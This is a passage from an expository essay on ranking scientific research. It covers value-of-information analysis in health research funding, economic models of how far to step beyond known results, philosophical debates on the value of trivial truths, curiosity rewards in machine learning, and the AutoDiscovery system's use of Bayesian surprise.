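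None of these quantities can be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what a study finds. This is true only for someone who faces the decision alone, since other people may use the same finding to do harm.

### From one patient to a research budget

To compare the study's value with its cost, a funder has to multiply the value per person by the number of people the study would help. If each unit of benefit is worth £100, 20,000 patients a year face the choice, and the answer stays relevant for ten years, the 80% study is worth 200,000 × £100, or £20 million, ignoring discounting. If it costs £5 million, its expected net benefit of sampling (its value minus its cost) is £15 million. If the study takes three years, only patients in the remaining seven years benefit, and the net gain falls to £9 million.

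This calculation ignores patients' ability to pay, so it avoids the main fault of the market signal. It also differs from a rule based on disease burden, because if doctors already know which available treatment is best, another trial of the same treatments is worth nothing, however much suffering the disease causes. The number of patients still matters a great deal. With 200 patients a year instead of 20,000, the same three-year study would be worth £140,000, which is too little to justify spending £5 million on it.

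*Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (Glynn, Gc and colleagues) applies this kind of calculation to a real British trial that would compare two kinds of rehabilitation after shoulder surgery, using a 100-point scale of pain and disability. In a pilot study, patients who directed their own rehabilitation early did 5.5 points better on average, but the uncertainty ranged from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. There was therefore a 22% chance that early self-directed rehabilitation was worse.

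About 9,000 people have this surgery each year. Multiplying the chance of each possible mistake by its size gives an expected loss of 8,584 points a year. Over 20 years, with later benefits discounted, that comes to 123,467 points. The trial would take four and a half years to report, which cuts the figure to 87,727. It would cost about £1.8 million, which is £21 for each point avoided if the trial settled the question completely. The applicants included the analysis in their proposal, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the trial.

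The calculation needs only nine inputs, most of which already appear in grant applications. But whether £21 per point on a shoulder pain scale is good value compared with a study of asthma or depression depends on how much a point matters.

### When the outcomes stop mattering

The treatment example also shows how the value of information would fall in a world with few unmet needs. If the standard treatment stays at 10 and the differences between the options shrink to a tenth, the new treatment is worth either 10.4 or 9.4. Which treatment is better is just as uncertain as before, but the EVPI falls from 2 to 0.2, and the value of the 80% study falls to 0.1 per person. For the original 200,000 patients, the study is worth £2 million, less than its £5 million cost.

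If the stakes of every question shrank in the same proportion, the questions would stay in the same order by value, although fewer would be worth their cost. If the stakes fell to zero, that order would disappear. The new treatment would be worth 10 whatever the facts were, so no result could improve anyone's choice and every study would be worth nothing. A funder could still sort studies by cost, but the best decision would be to run none of them. Scientists might still be curious about how the treatment works, and the study would reduce their uncertainty as much as before, but EVPI does not count that reduction as valuable in itself.

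The value of information can replace a missing price only when people already care about the outcome.

### How health funders have used it

Early British pilots showed that value-of-information analysis was feasible. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, applied it to topics that the National Health Service's research programme was considering, including screening for an eye disease and manual therapy for asthma. For each topic, the researchers built a model of the clinical decision, worked out how uncertain it was, and then estimated what more research would be worth. This took about six weeks of a researcher's time per topic, spread over 10 to 12 weeks.

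A second pilot covered six topics for NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, found that the EVPI for England and Wales ranged from £2.8 million for a cervical screening technique to £865 million, about 300 times as much, for drugs that prevent further attacks in stroke patients. Both questions had come out of the same appraisal process. The low figure suggested that an existing recommendation for more research on the screening technique shouldn't be a priority.

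Getting committees to act on such numbers has been harder. The best test comes from SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (2018), Carlson, Kim and colleagues gave SWOG's executive committee value estimates for nine proposed trials, ranging from a loss of $2.1 billion to a gain of $16.46 billion. Committee members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, before and after seeing its estimate.

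Scores changed for eight of the nine proposals, and so did the rankings, but no decision to approve or reject a trial changed. The changes in score were not significantly linked to the estimates. Seven proposals got worse scores, including two with positive estimates. The trial for cancers whose original site is unknown had by far the highest estimate, but it had the worst score before the committee saw that estimate and the same score afterwards. The committee may have had good reasons, such as doubts about feasibility, but it evidently wasn't ranking trials by the value of information.

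Some of the investigators objected to the measure. Expensive drugs made many trials look worthless, and the investigators argued that they didn't control drug prices, so Carlson and colleagues added a version that left out treatment costs. Others said that the measure put rare cancers at a disadvantage, which led to a version that calculated value per patient. A breast cancer trial and a bladder cancer trial were both worth $2.4 billion across all patients, but the breast cancer trial was worth more than five times as much per patient.

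At the end, 42% of the committee supported adding the analysis to their reviews and 41% were neutral. Carlson and colleagues also report that British committees had found such results interesting and potentially useful but hadn't changed their decisions either. Carlson and colleagues think the barriers are more cultural than technical.

Formal use of value-of-information analysis is still uncommon. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of trial networks and funders, found that more than two thirds set priorities through discussion and consensus, and only a small proportion used quantitative methods. Informal use may be more common. One participant in *How can health economics be used in the design and analysis*, a qualitative study of clinical trials, suggested that rules of thumb based on the same ideas are common.

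*Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (Gkekas, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used the value of information to rank 53 ways of recruiting volunteers for trials and 51 ways of keeping them in. Telephone reminders, which clearly improve recruitment, scored zero for further research. Rewriting the information given to participants scored 10.76 extra participants retained per 1,000, because nobody knows whether it helps or does harm. Strategies qualify for more research if they score above the median for their group, so half will always qualify, even if none is worth the cost of another study.

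### Average effects or individual differences?

Most of these analyses concern the average patient, but medical researchers also have to choose between measuring a treatment's average effect more precisely and finding out which patients it suits. In the two-treatment example, suppose doctors know for certain that the new treatment is worth 14 to half of patients and 4 to the rest. Its average of 9 is below the standard treatment's 10, so everyone gets the standard treatment, and another trial of the average effect is worth nothing. A blood test that told the two groups apart would be worth 2 per person.

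*A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath, October 2026) puts population and precision research on the same scale. It defines six states of knowledge. Knowledge of the average effects is either current or perfect, and in each case doctors can give everyone the same treatment, choose according to one predicted outcome, or choose the best treatment for each individual. The value of a research direction is the difference in net benefit between two of these states.

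In a simulation of a disease with three possible treatments and 10,000 patients, perfect knowledge of the treatments' average effects was worth $8,271 per patient, while choosing the best treatment for each individual was worth between $22,676 and $76,297. Knowing which patients would enter the more severe stage of the disease was worth at most $5,634, so better estimates of the average effects would be a higher priority than predicting who would enter that stage.

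The range for individual treatment is wide because each patient gets only one treatment, so analysts have to assume how well the same patient would have done on the others. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to research on averages. Very large trials can come close to perfect knowledge of an average effect, but part of the variation between patients may be chance that no blood test could predict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that perfect prediction is rarely possible and that the framework still needs testing on real decisions.

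### What the method needs, and how far its defenders can help

Every calculation above started with a decision that somebody expected to make, such as which treatment NICE should recommend. Much basic research has no such decision to inform. The discoverer of a new particle, for example, has no list of options to choose from. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, partly avoid the problem by treating an estimate as a decision. They wanted to know which new data would most improve estimates of how common HIV is among men in London who have sex with men. If the loss from a bad estimate is the square of its error, EVPI is the current variance of the estimate, and a study is worth the amount by which it is expected to reduce that variance.

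This works well when the quantity to estimate is fixed. With several quantities, someone has to decide how to weigh them. Jackson and colleagues describe one measure that treats equal absolute reductions in variance as equally valuable, and another that treats equal percentage reductions that way. The two can favour different studies, and neither shows whether it is better to know the number of HIV infections or the mass of a neutron star.

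A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell is another partial solution. It identifies when one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible decision and every prior belief. A study that is right 90% of the time beats one that is right 80% of the time in this sense, because anyone could turn the first into the second by reversing one in eight of its results at random. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends this test for drug discovery and materials science, where the goal may be partly unknown. But the test can't rank most pairs of studies, and certainly not studies of unrelated questions.

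The method also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities that people assign before the research. Experts at SWOG found these hard to give. The result can be very sensitive to them, as the treatment example shows:

| Chance that the new treatment is worth 14 | Best choice without research | EVPI per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Standard | 0.4 |
| 50% | Standard | 2.0 |
| 60% | Either | 2.4 |
| 90% | New | 0.6 |

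The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different assumptions. Suppose the funder could instead answer another question worth 1 per person for the same number of people at the same cost. The treatment question is worth more for any prior between 25% and about 83%, so experts who disagree within that range can still agree on what to study. Disagreement that extends beyond that range affects the choice. Sensitivity analysis helps less with possibilities that nobody has put in the model. The NICE pilot found that leaving out a relevant treatment can greatly change the value of research, even when it doesn't change which treatment doctors should use.

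Then there is the measure of benefit. Health economists usually calculate

net benefit = λ × health gained − cost

where λ (lambda) is the amount a health system will pay for one unit of health. Ranking studies this way doesn't require a market for research, but it does require prices for treatments and a decision about λ. If prices lost their meaning, analysts could count costs in scarce resources such as laboratory hours. They would still have to decide how much health justifies an hour.

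Computing time used to be a serious objection too. The standard way to calculate EVSI is to simulate thousands of possible studies and, for each one, thousands of possible states of the world. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with four faster ones. For a chemotherapy model, the standard method took 42 days and the others took between 1.5 and 7.5 minutes. For a chronic pain model, it took 155 days and the others took between 2.5 and 86 minutes. The faster methods gave estimates close to those of the standard method, though one failed when the proposed study was very large. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for problems of this kind. Glynn and colleagues think the main obstacle now is the time it takes to build and check the model of the decision.

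### What an AI scientist could add

AI systems could probably take over the building of models. An AI scientist could read the literature on a treatment, construct the model, and compare thousands of study designs, whereas a committee sees only one. It could also repeat the analysis whenever new results appeared. Its probability estimates might be better than a committee member's, because its developers can test them against the results of many past studies, provided that it hasn't already seen those results. Committee members rarely make enough forecasts for anyone to know how reliable their estimates are.

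AI researchers are starting to build such judgements into their systems. *JANUS* (2026) describes an autonomous research system that scores each proposal on how much it would improve on the best result so far, how much it would clarify which direction to pursue next, and what new opportunities it would open. The second score is close to the value of information, where the decision is which research direction to choose. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) reports that a measure of information per unit of cost agreed with the judgements of six AI models and 18 people. It also points out that an instruction that leaves details open can lead to experiments of quite different value. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the chosen experiments were more useful.

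Planning a series of experiments is harder than choosing one. King notes that finding the cheapest sequence is computationally intractable in general, so AI scientists have to use shortcuts, such as always choosing the best next step. This shortcut can miss valuable research. Suppose the new treatment is worth 14 if two independent facts are both true, each with a 50% chance, and 4 otherwise. Learning that one fact is true raises the treatment's average value only to 9, which is still below the standard treatment's 10. Doctors would therefore not switch, and either study alone is worth nothing. Together, the two studies are worth 1 per person, but an AI scientist that looked only one step ahead would run neither. Basic research often involves much longer chains of studies.

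Better estimates also won't prevent mistakes that all the estimates share. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their programme. This is sensible because an AI scientist that is wrongly certain of something will assign no value to checking it.

AI will also change the costs in Peirce's ratio, and any questions it makes much cheaper to answer should move up the list. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) worry that scientists' unstated standards for what is worth pursuing will drift towards whatever AI makes easy. An explicit calculation would at least show whether a question had moved up because it was cheap to answer or because the answer mattered.

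People would still have to give the AI scientist the value judgments behind the other half of the ratio. In the treatment example, it could improve the estimate of a 50% chance, design a study that was right more than 80% of the time, and find out how many patients there are. It could also predict how much longer patients would live on each treatment and how much pain they would have. But more data on the treatments wouldn't settle how to turn those predictions into 14, 10 and 4, because that requires deciding how much a year of life is worth compared with a year without pain, and whether a year counts equally for everyone.

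## What is knowledge worth before anyone has a use for it?

Value-of-information analysis can't rank basic research that doesn't inform any known decision, but there are two main reasons to think such research is valuable anyway. It may help with decisions nobody can yet foresee, an idea economists have modelled mathematically. Knowledge may also be good in itself, though philosophers disagree about how that could be true of trivial facts.

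### How far to go from what is already known

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) models a society that might have to act on any question and cares about every question equally. The questions lie on a line, and nearby questions tend to have similar answers. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) uses doses of a drug as an example. Suppose researchers have measured the effect of a 50 mg dose and nothing higher. Doctors can guess that 51 mg will do much the same, but a guess about 70 mg will be far less reliable.

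In the model, the answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path that tends to drift further from any given point as the distance grows. The best guess for a dose above 50 mg is the effect at 50 mg, and the variance of the guess (its average squared error) grows in proportion to the distance. If researchers also know the effect of a higher dose, the best guess for a dose in between lies on the straight line joining the two results, and

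variance = d × (X − d) ÷ X

Here X is the gap between the two known doses and d is the distance to either one. The variance is zero at both known doses and reaches its maximum, X ÷ 4, halfway between them.

A guess is worth 1 − variance ÷ q, so a certain answer is worth 1. Playing safe is worth 0, so people do better to ignore the guess once its variance exceeds q. The value of what society knows is the sum of these values over all questions.

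To put numbers on this, let the variance grow by 1 for every mg beyond the highest known dose, and let q be 10. A discovery d mg beyond that dose then adds

d − d² ÷ (6 × q)

for distances up to 4q. The first term counts the doses that now lie between two known results, and the second is a deduction for imprecise guesses about them. Testing 60 mg adds only 8.3, because it improves guesses over a short range. Testing 80 mg adds 15. Testing 110 mg adds 11.5 (by a longer formula), because guesses about doses between roughly 63 and 97 mg would still be too poor to use. The best distance is always 3q, which here is 30 mg.

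Researchers can also fill gaps between doses they have already tested. If they know the effects of 50 mg and 110 mg, testing 80 mg adds 18.5, more than any step beyond 110 mg could add. If they know the effects of 50 mg and 80 mg, testing 65 mg adds only 7.5, because doctors could already guess the effect fairly well. Filling a gap is better than testing beyond the known range only when the gap is wider than about 43 mg.

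### When a leap pays off

Research also costs money and can fail. In the model, a researcher searches a range of possible answers, and the cost of a given chance of success rises in proportion to the variance. Researchers therefore choose a step of between 20 and 30 mg, shorter than the best distance, and sometimes find nothing. Carnehl and Schneider ask whether a funder should push them towards a "moonshot", a discovery more than 3q away.

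Gans (2026) points out in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* that if research were free, leaping ahead would not be better than taking smaller steps. Two steps of 30 mg are worth 15 after the first and 30 after the second. A leap to 110 mg, followed by a test at 80 mg, is worth 11.5 and then the same 30. Society ends up knowing the same things either way, but the leap gives it less useful knowledge in the meantime.

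When research is costly, the leap also makes later research cheaper. A researcher who knows only the 50 mg result faces a variance of 30 when testing 80 mg. One who also knows the 110 mg result faces a variance of 15 and can have the same chance of success at half the cost. Carnehl and Schneider show that this saving can make a moonshot worthwhile if the funder is patient and the cost of research is moderate. If research is very expensive, the next researcher will probably fail even with the extra result. A leap that goes much too far is also a mistake, because the distant result barely helps anyone search the space in between.

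Their proof assumes that the funder doesn't pay for the leap, though they report that numerical simulations including this cost gave the same result. Oddly, the result implies that as AI scientists make research cheaper, ordinary steps get longer and the case for moonshots gets weaker. That case would survive mainly where testing stays expensive, as in clinical trials.

The model is less helpful for choosing a research direction. Carnehl and Schneider extend it to many lines of questions, but every question counts equally, so the model gives a funder no reason to prefer a line about drug doses to one about shades of paint. A funder would also need some way to measure the distance between questions, which is easy for doses but much harder for theories of memory.

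### What happens when AI can fill the gaps

Gans's extension adds an AI tool for the people who use knowledge, such as the doctors in the example. The tool gives a perfect answer to any question between two known results, provided that they are no further apart than its range. It is no help with wider gaps or with questions beyond the highest known dose. A step within the tool's range is worth its full length, with no deduction for imprecision. If research is free and q is still 10, the best next step is:

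| Range of the AI tool | Best next step | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 30 mg | 15 |
| 10 mg | 30 mg | 15 |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 |
| 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 |

With the weak tool, a researcher could take a 10 mg step and let the AI fill in the rest, but that would be worth only 10, so ignoring the tool is better. With the moderate tool, a 20 mg step is worth more than the old 30 mg step, so the researcher takes the shorter step. With the strong tool, the researcher can go further than before and still leave no uncertainty. The researcher's best choice changes at ranges of 1.5q and 3q, or 15 and 30 mg.

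So better AI could make research less novel at first and more novel later. Gans argues that the less novel research is still an improvement because decisions get better, from 15 to 20 in this case. But researchers in the model care only about the immediate benefit. A planner who also cared about later discoveries would keep taking longer steps until the tool improved further.

Gans's model simplifies by assuming that the AI is perfect within its range and useless outside it. Gans expects that a more gradual decline in accuracy would blur the boundaries without removing the pattern. The bigger limitation is that the AI only interpolates. An AI scientist that makes discoveries beyond the frontier would act more like a reduction in the cost of research, which lengthens the steps from the start.

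Some evidence suggests that AI affects different kinds of novelty differently. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI as a tool tended to combine existing ideas in new ways but was less strongly linked to new phrases. Research that adapted AI to its own purposes had the strongest link to new phrases. However, the paper compares ways of using AI, while Gans's prediction is about how capable the AI is.

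### Research as an option

In Carnehl and Schneider's model, the funder knows roughly what each discovery would add. A real funder often doesn't, but can decide whether to continue after seeing the first results. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such a choice open.

Suppose that developing a new material would cost £20 million, with a 10% chance of producing something worth £100 million. The average return is £10 million, which is less than the cost, so nobody should start. Now suppose that a £2 million study of the underlying physics would show whether the material could work. One time in ten the answer is yes, and the funder goes ahead and gains £80 million after development costs. Otherwise the funder stops there. The study is therefore worth £8 million on average, or £6 million after its own cost, although its results have no direct use. The £8 million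 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for the later decision on whether to develop the material.

Option value tends to be highest when the outcome is most uncertain. If the material instead had a 1% chance of being worth £1 billion, the average return on development would still be £10 million, but the study would be worth £7.8 million after subtracting its cost, instead of £6 million. The funder gains from the larger prize and can still avoid the £20 million loss. This is a reason to explore unlikely ideas cheaply before anyone commits to them.

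The same reasoning applies to results whose only effect is to open other questions. If an earlier experiment costs £1 million and has a 50% chance of making the £2 million study possible, it is worth £3 million (half of £6 million) minus its £1 million cost, or £2 million. In principle, a funder could work back in this way through any number of steps.

In practice, the probabilities are hard to estimate, since Nelson found that the people involved often hadn't even imagined where their research would lead. AI systems might do better. King thinks they can estimate how far answering a question would reduce scientific uncertainty, connect fields or enable further experiments. But the number of questions a result opens is a poor measure of its worth. In the example, all of the value comes from the material at the end. If nobody wanted it, the study would be worth nothing, and so would the experiment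 that led to the study. The chain has to end in something that matters for its own sake, and knowledge itself is one candidate.

### The problem of trivial truths

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes epistemic value as the value of successes such as true belief, knowledge and understanding. These are often useful, but many philosophers think they are also good for their own sake. If so, we would have a reason to do research even in a world with no unmet needs. But auf der Straße (2013) argues in *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn’t* that people value true beliefs only for what they can do with them.

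The simplest version of the idea is veritism, the view that only true beliefs have basic epistemic value. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, illustrates an obvious objection with two truths, one about the distance between two grains of sand and the other about how stars form from collapsing clouds of hydrogen. Anyone who cared about knowledge would rather learn the second. But if truth were all that mattered, the two would seem equally good, and measuring sand might be the best way to spend a life. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who turns down an evening of memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed anything.

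People rarely make the mistake of collecting trivial truths, such as the numbers in a phone book, because they get bored. An AI scientist that earned a point for every new truth could make this mistake on a huge scale, by adding up pairs of numbers forever.

### Can any reply rank the truths?

Treanor replies that nobody has shown that the two sentences contain the same amount of truth. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only about the daughter, even though each has learned one true sentence. The sentences about sand and stars also contain several truths each. The one about stars, for example, implies that stars form, that they form from clouds, and that the clouds contain hydrogen. Treanor doesn't claim to know which sentence contains more truth, and compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs. But without a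 proper measure, nobody can rule out that preferring the sentence about stars is just preferring more truth to less.

Hu (2016) replies with a more lopsided case in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*. One person knows how many commas appear on each page of the more than two million books published since 1990. Another knows only that combustion needs oxygen. The second person's knowledge seems more valuable, but it would be absurd to say it contains more truths. Hu adds that if "contains" means "logically implies", every belief contains infinitely many truths, so counting them can't produce a ranking. A computer could count bits of data instead, but that would rank the comma counts far above the fact about combustion.

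Another reply is that general truths are worth more. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave a similar reply to Tolstoy, who thought science for its own sake was absurd because there are infinitely many facts and people have better things to do than count ladybugs. (Today in Science History's *Ladybug Quotes* reprints Poincaré's account of the complaint.) Poincaré thought scientists should look for facts they can use again and again. A machine could apply this rule by counting the cases a statement covers, but it would then rank a truth about every grain of sand on Earth far above a truth about every person.

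Explanatory depth looks more promising. The theory of star formation explains many observations with a few assumptions, while the distance between two grains of sand explains almost nothing. A machine could estimate depth by measuring how much a theory shortens the description of the data, since a formula that replaces a table of a million measurements has captured a pattern. But a formula that predicted a million comma counts would score as well as one that predicted the brightness of a million stars, if both shortened their tables equally. Someone would still have to decide to leave the commas out of the data or give the stars more weight.

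According to Hu, *Getting it Right* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm, 2013) holds that a truth is significant to the extent that it answers a question we want answered. Hu objects that the value then can't come from truth alone, and proposes that truth and significance make a belief valuable only in combination. That may rescue veritism, but it leaves open what makes a belief significant.

Dunn (2023), in *A solution, and a problem, for veritism*, compares this kind of reply to John Stuart Mill's claim that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others. The comparison suggests that the standard for truths would come from people's preferences, since Mill's test for a higher pleasure was whether people who had experienced both kinds preferred it. If AI scientists counted among the inquirers, a million copies of a system that wanted comma counts could make comma counts significant.

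None of these replies gives a machine a ranking free of human standards. Explanatory depth comes closest, because a machine could do most of the ranking once people have chosen the data and decided how to weigh it. Veritism also makes it matter who knows a result, because it values true beliefs rather than true sentences. An unread theorem in a database would add nothing unless the AI system's own grasp of it counted.

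### Beetles, mathematics and physics

Suppose a funder has to choose between a catalogue of beetle species, a problem in pure mathematics, and the question of why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. If knowledge matters because it may help with later decisions, the catalogue would probably come first and the physics question last. The order would probably be reversed if knowledge matters because of what it explains.

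Related beetles tend to resemble each other, so describing one species improves guesses about others, such as whether a beetle that has just arrived in a country will damage crops. Carnehl and Schneider's model suggests that researchers should concentrate on cataloguing poorly known families before completing well-known ones. If an AI tool could reliably infer a beetle's habits from those of its relatives, researchers could space their studies more widely. They would also have a deadline, because some species may die out before anyone collects them. However, another entry in the catalogue has little explanatory value unless it helps to reveal a pattern in how beetles evolved.

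The mathematics problem needs no laboratory and will still be there in a century. Its solution may never inform a decision, but the methods used to solve it may help elsewhere. Number theory had few practical uses until cryptographers began to rely on it in the 1970s. The problem is therefore an option with a small chance of a large benefit, and it needs fairly few resources as long as it doesn't take too much compute. On the second view, a proof that shows why a pattern holds for all numbers would rank well above one that only checks a very long list of cases. Covering infinitely many cases isn't enough either, since the fact that any number plus zero equals itself also does that.

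If we knew why matter outnumbers antimatter, we would know why there are stars, planets and people at all, so this may well be the deepest of the three questions. It is also the furthest from any decision anyone expects to make, and answering it might take an accelerator costing billions of pounds. In the new material example, the preliminary study was not worthwhile if it cost more than £8 million. The same reasoning would count heavily against the accelerator, but much less against a cheap new analysis of existing measurements.

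## Can curiosity serve as a rule for choosing research?

A curious scientist may want to know how a treatment works even if the answer will never change what a doctor does. Since 1990, computer scientists have tried to build a similar motive into machines using intrinsic rewards, which a learning system gives itself for novelty, surprise or learning, independent of any outside task. These rewards don't depend on customers or patients, so they would remain if market and need-based signals disappeared.

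Most of these systems have had an outside task as well, such as finding the exit of a maze. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual formula:

total reward = outside reward + β × intrinsic reward

Here β (beta) sets how much curiosity counts. In a maze, the outside reward comes only at the exit, and curiosity keeps the system exploring until it gets there. An AI scientist without any outside signal would have only the intrinsic reward, so curiosity would also have to determine the goal of its research.

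### Five formulas for curiosity

Researchers have proposed at least five formulas for curiosity. In the table, p is the system's belief in a possibility before an experiment, and q is its belief afterwards.

| Objective | Reward for an experiment |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | (result − prediction)² |
| Learning progress | earlier prediction error − current prediction error |
| Bayesian surprise | sum over all possibilities of q × log₂(q ÷ p) |
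| Expected information gain | sum over all possible results of the chance of each × the Bayesian surprise it would cause |
| Novelty search | average distance from the k most similar earlier results |

A system can calculate expected information gain before it runs an experiment. It can measure prediction error, learning progress and Bayesian surprise only afterwards, so it has to estimate them from similar past experiments.

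The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built several of the early systems and describes them in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). In 1990 he rewarded a neural network for its prediction errors, optimistically assuming that a network with large errors would go on to reduce them. A year later he rewarded improvement instead and added a second network that learned to predict how much the first would change. A 1995 version measured the distance between beliefs before and after an observation. Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti later named this distance Bayesian surprise and used it to explain where people look.

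Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed learning progress as a reward for robots. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes their general scheme, in which a robot's reward can be proportional to the improvement in its predictions. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search instead favours whatever is least like what the system has already tried, without using prediction.

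### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error can keep a machine watching random events it can't learn to predict, which is a well-known flaw. Suppose a machine can watch one of two coins. One is fair, and the other always alternates between heads and tails. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for the fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. For the alternating coin, the error might fall from 0.25 to 0.15, then 0.05, then zero as the machine learns the pattern.

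Over 1,000 flips, a reward for prediction error adds up to 250 for the fair coin and 0.45 for the alternating one, so the machine would watch the fair coin and learn nothing. A reward for learning progress adds up to zero for the fair coin and 0.25 (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) for the alternating one. A machine with this reward would watch the alternating coin until it had learned the pattern, then look for something else.

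Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a curious agent exploring a maze can get stuck in front of a screen showing static. One attempted solution was to make the agent ignore anything it couldn't affect. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control, because it could then cause the noise itself. An AI scientist can always cause noise too, since it designs its own experiments. For example, it could run a trial with five patients, which will give unpredictable results.

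Learning progress avoids the trap but is hard to measure. Comparing one earlier error with one current error can give a negative reward even when the system has learned something. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate what the earlier error would have been on average. In their tests, this led agents to explore more of a maze and score higher in Atari games. But *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in WorldLLM, a system that refines written hypotheses about its surroundings, prediction error worked best, and learning progress did worse because the system couldn't estimate it well.

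A harder problem for science is that recent progress is a poor guide to difficult questions. Schmidhuber's ideal system stops exploring data it can't yet explain if its experience so far suggests it never will. Until someone proves it, a famous conjecture that nobody has made progress on for 50 years looks much the same by this standard as a series of fair coin flips.

### Surprise in bits

For a claim that is either true or false, Bayesian surprise comes to

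surprise = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The unit is the bit. Someone who starts at 0.5 and then learns the answer for certain has gained one bit. Smaller changes of belief give:

| Belief before | Belief after | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.02 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 bits |

Bayesian surprise differs from Shannon surprisal, which measures how unlikely the data were. Krenn and Champion (2026) explain in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that Bayesian surprise is zero whenever an observation leaves beliefs unchanged. Any particular sequence of ten flips of a fair coin has a chance of 1 in 1,024, so its surprisal is ten bits. But somebody who already knew the coin was fair learns nothing about it from the flips, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise therefore avoids the noisy television problem too, as long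 as the system knows that the noise is noise.

The formula depends only on the beliefs held before and after seeing the evidence. Raising the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 2.5 bits whether the claim is that a cheap drug prevents malaria or that one white paint dries faster than another. Confirming a result that most people already believe scores about 0.02 bits, even if doctors are about to give the drug to 100 million people and a mistake would be disastrous. A system that maximised surprise would therefore do very little replication.

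The two-treatment example used earlier to explain the value of information also shows this. The study that was right 60% of the time had no value to doctors, but its expected information gain is 0.03 bits. The study that was right 80% of the time has an expected gain of 0.28 bits, which stays the same even if the difference between the treatments shrinks to zero. Information gain can still be calculated when needs are absent because it doesn't depend on them.

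Looking for large surprises is also different from trying to learn as much as possible. Suppose the system can run a perfect test of a claim it believes with probability 0.1. If the system is well calibrated, there is a 10% chance of a 3.3-bit surprise and a 90% chance of a 0.15-bit one, for an average of 0.47 bits. A perfect test of a claim it believes with probability 0.5 always gives one bit. A well-calibrated system would therefore learn more by testing claims it considers toss-ups, and testing unlikely claims would reliably produce large surprises only where the system is overconfident that they are false.

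### How AutoDiscovery chooses its questions

In *AUTODISCOVERY* (2025), Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues describe a system that uses Bayesian surprise to choose scientific hypotheses. Several of them work at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A user gives AutoDiscovery a dataset and a description of its contents, but no research question. One copy of a language model proposes an analysis, another predicts the result, which serves as the hypothesis, and others write the code, interpret the output and check the work.

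To measure belief, AutoDiscovery asks the language model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, since the answers vary. It then shows the model the result of the analysis and asks another 30 times. The two estimates of belief are

before = (1 + yes answers before) ÷ 32

after = (1 + yes answers before + yes answers after) ÷ 62

If the model outputs "yes" 6 times before it is given the evidence and 27 times after, belief rises from 0.22 to 0.55. AutoDiscovery counts a result as a surprise when belief crosses 0.5, so this result counts. With 22 "yes" outputs after the evidence, belief would have reached only 0.47, and the result wouldn't have counted.

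The second estimate includes the earlier answers because new evidence too easily overrides a language model's initial answers. In one check, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 contradicting it, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had started with no view. Combining both sets of answers gave 0.74.

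Each hypothesis can lead to follow-up hypotheses, so together they form a tree. To pick the next one, AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It gives each branch a score:

score = surprises per test + C × √(2 × ln(tests in the parent branch) ÷ tests in this branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the system has hardly explored. C sets the balance between them. Suppose C is 1 and the system has run ten tests on branch A, five of them surprising, and two on branch B, neither surprising. A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.6, so the system tries B again. If B still has no surprises after ten tests, it scores 0.8 against 1.3 for A, and the system goes back to A.

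### How well it worked

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, testing up to 500 hypotheses on each. They compared tree search with four simpler methods: proposing every hypothesis independently, following a single chain, always expanding the branch with the best record, and keeping only the best eight candidates at each stage. Tree search found 5–29% more surprises than these methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

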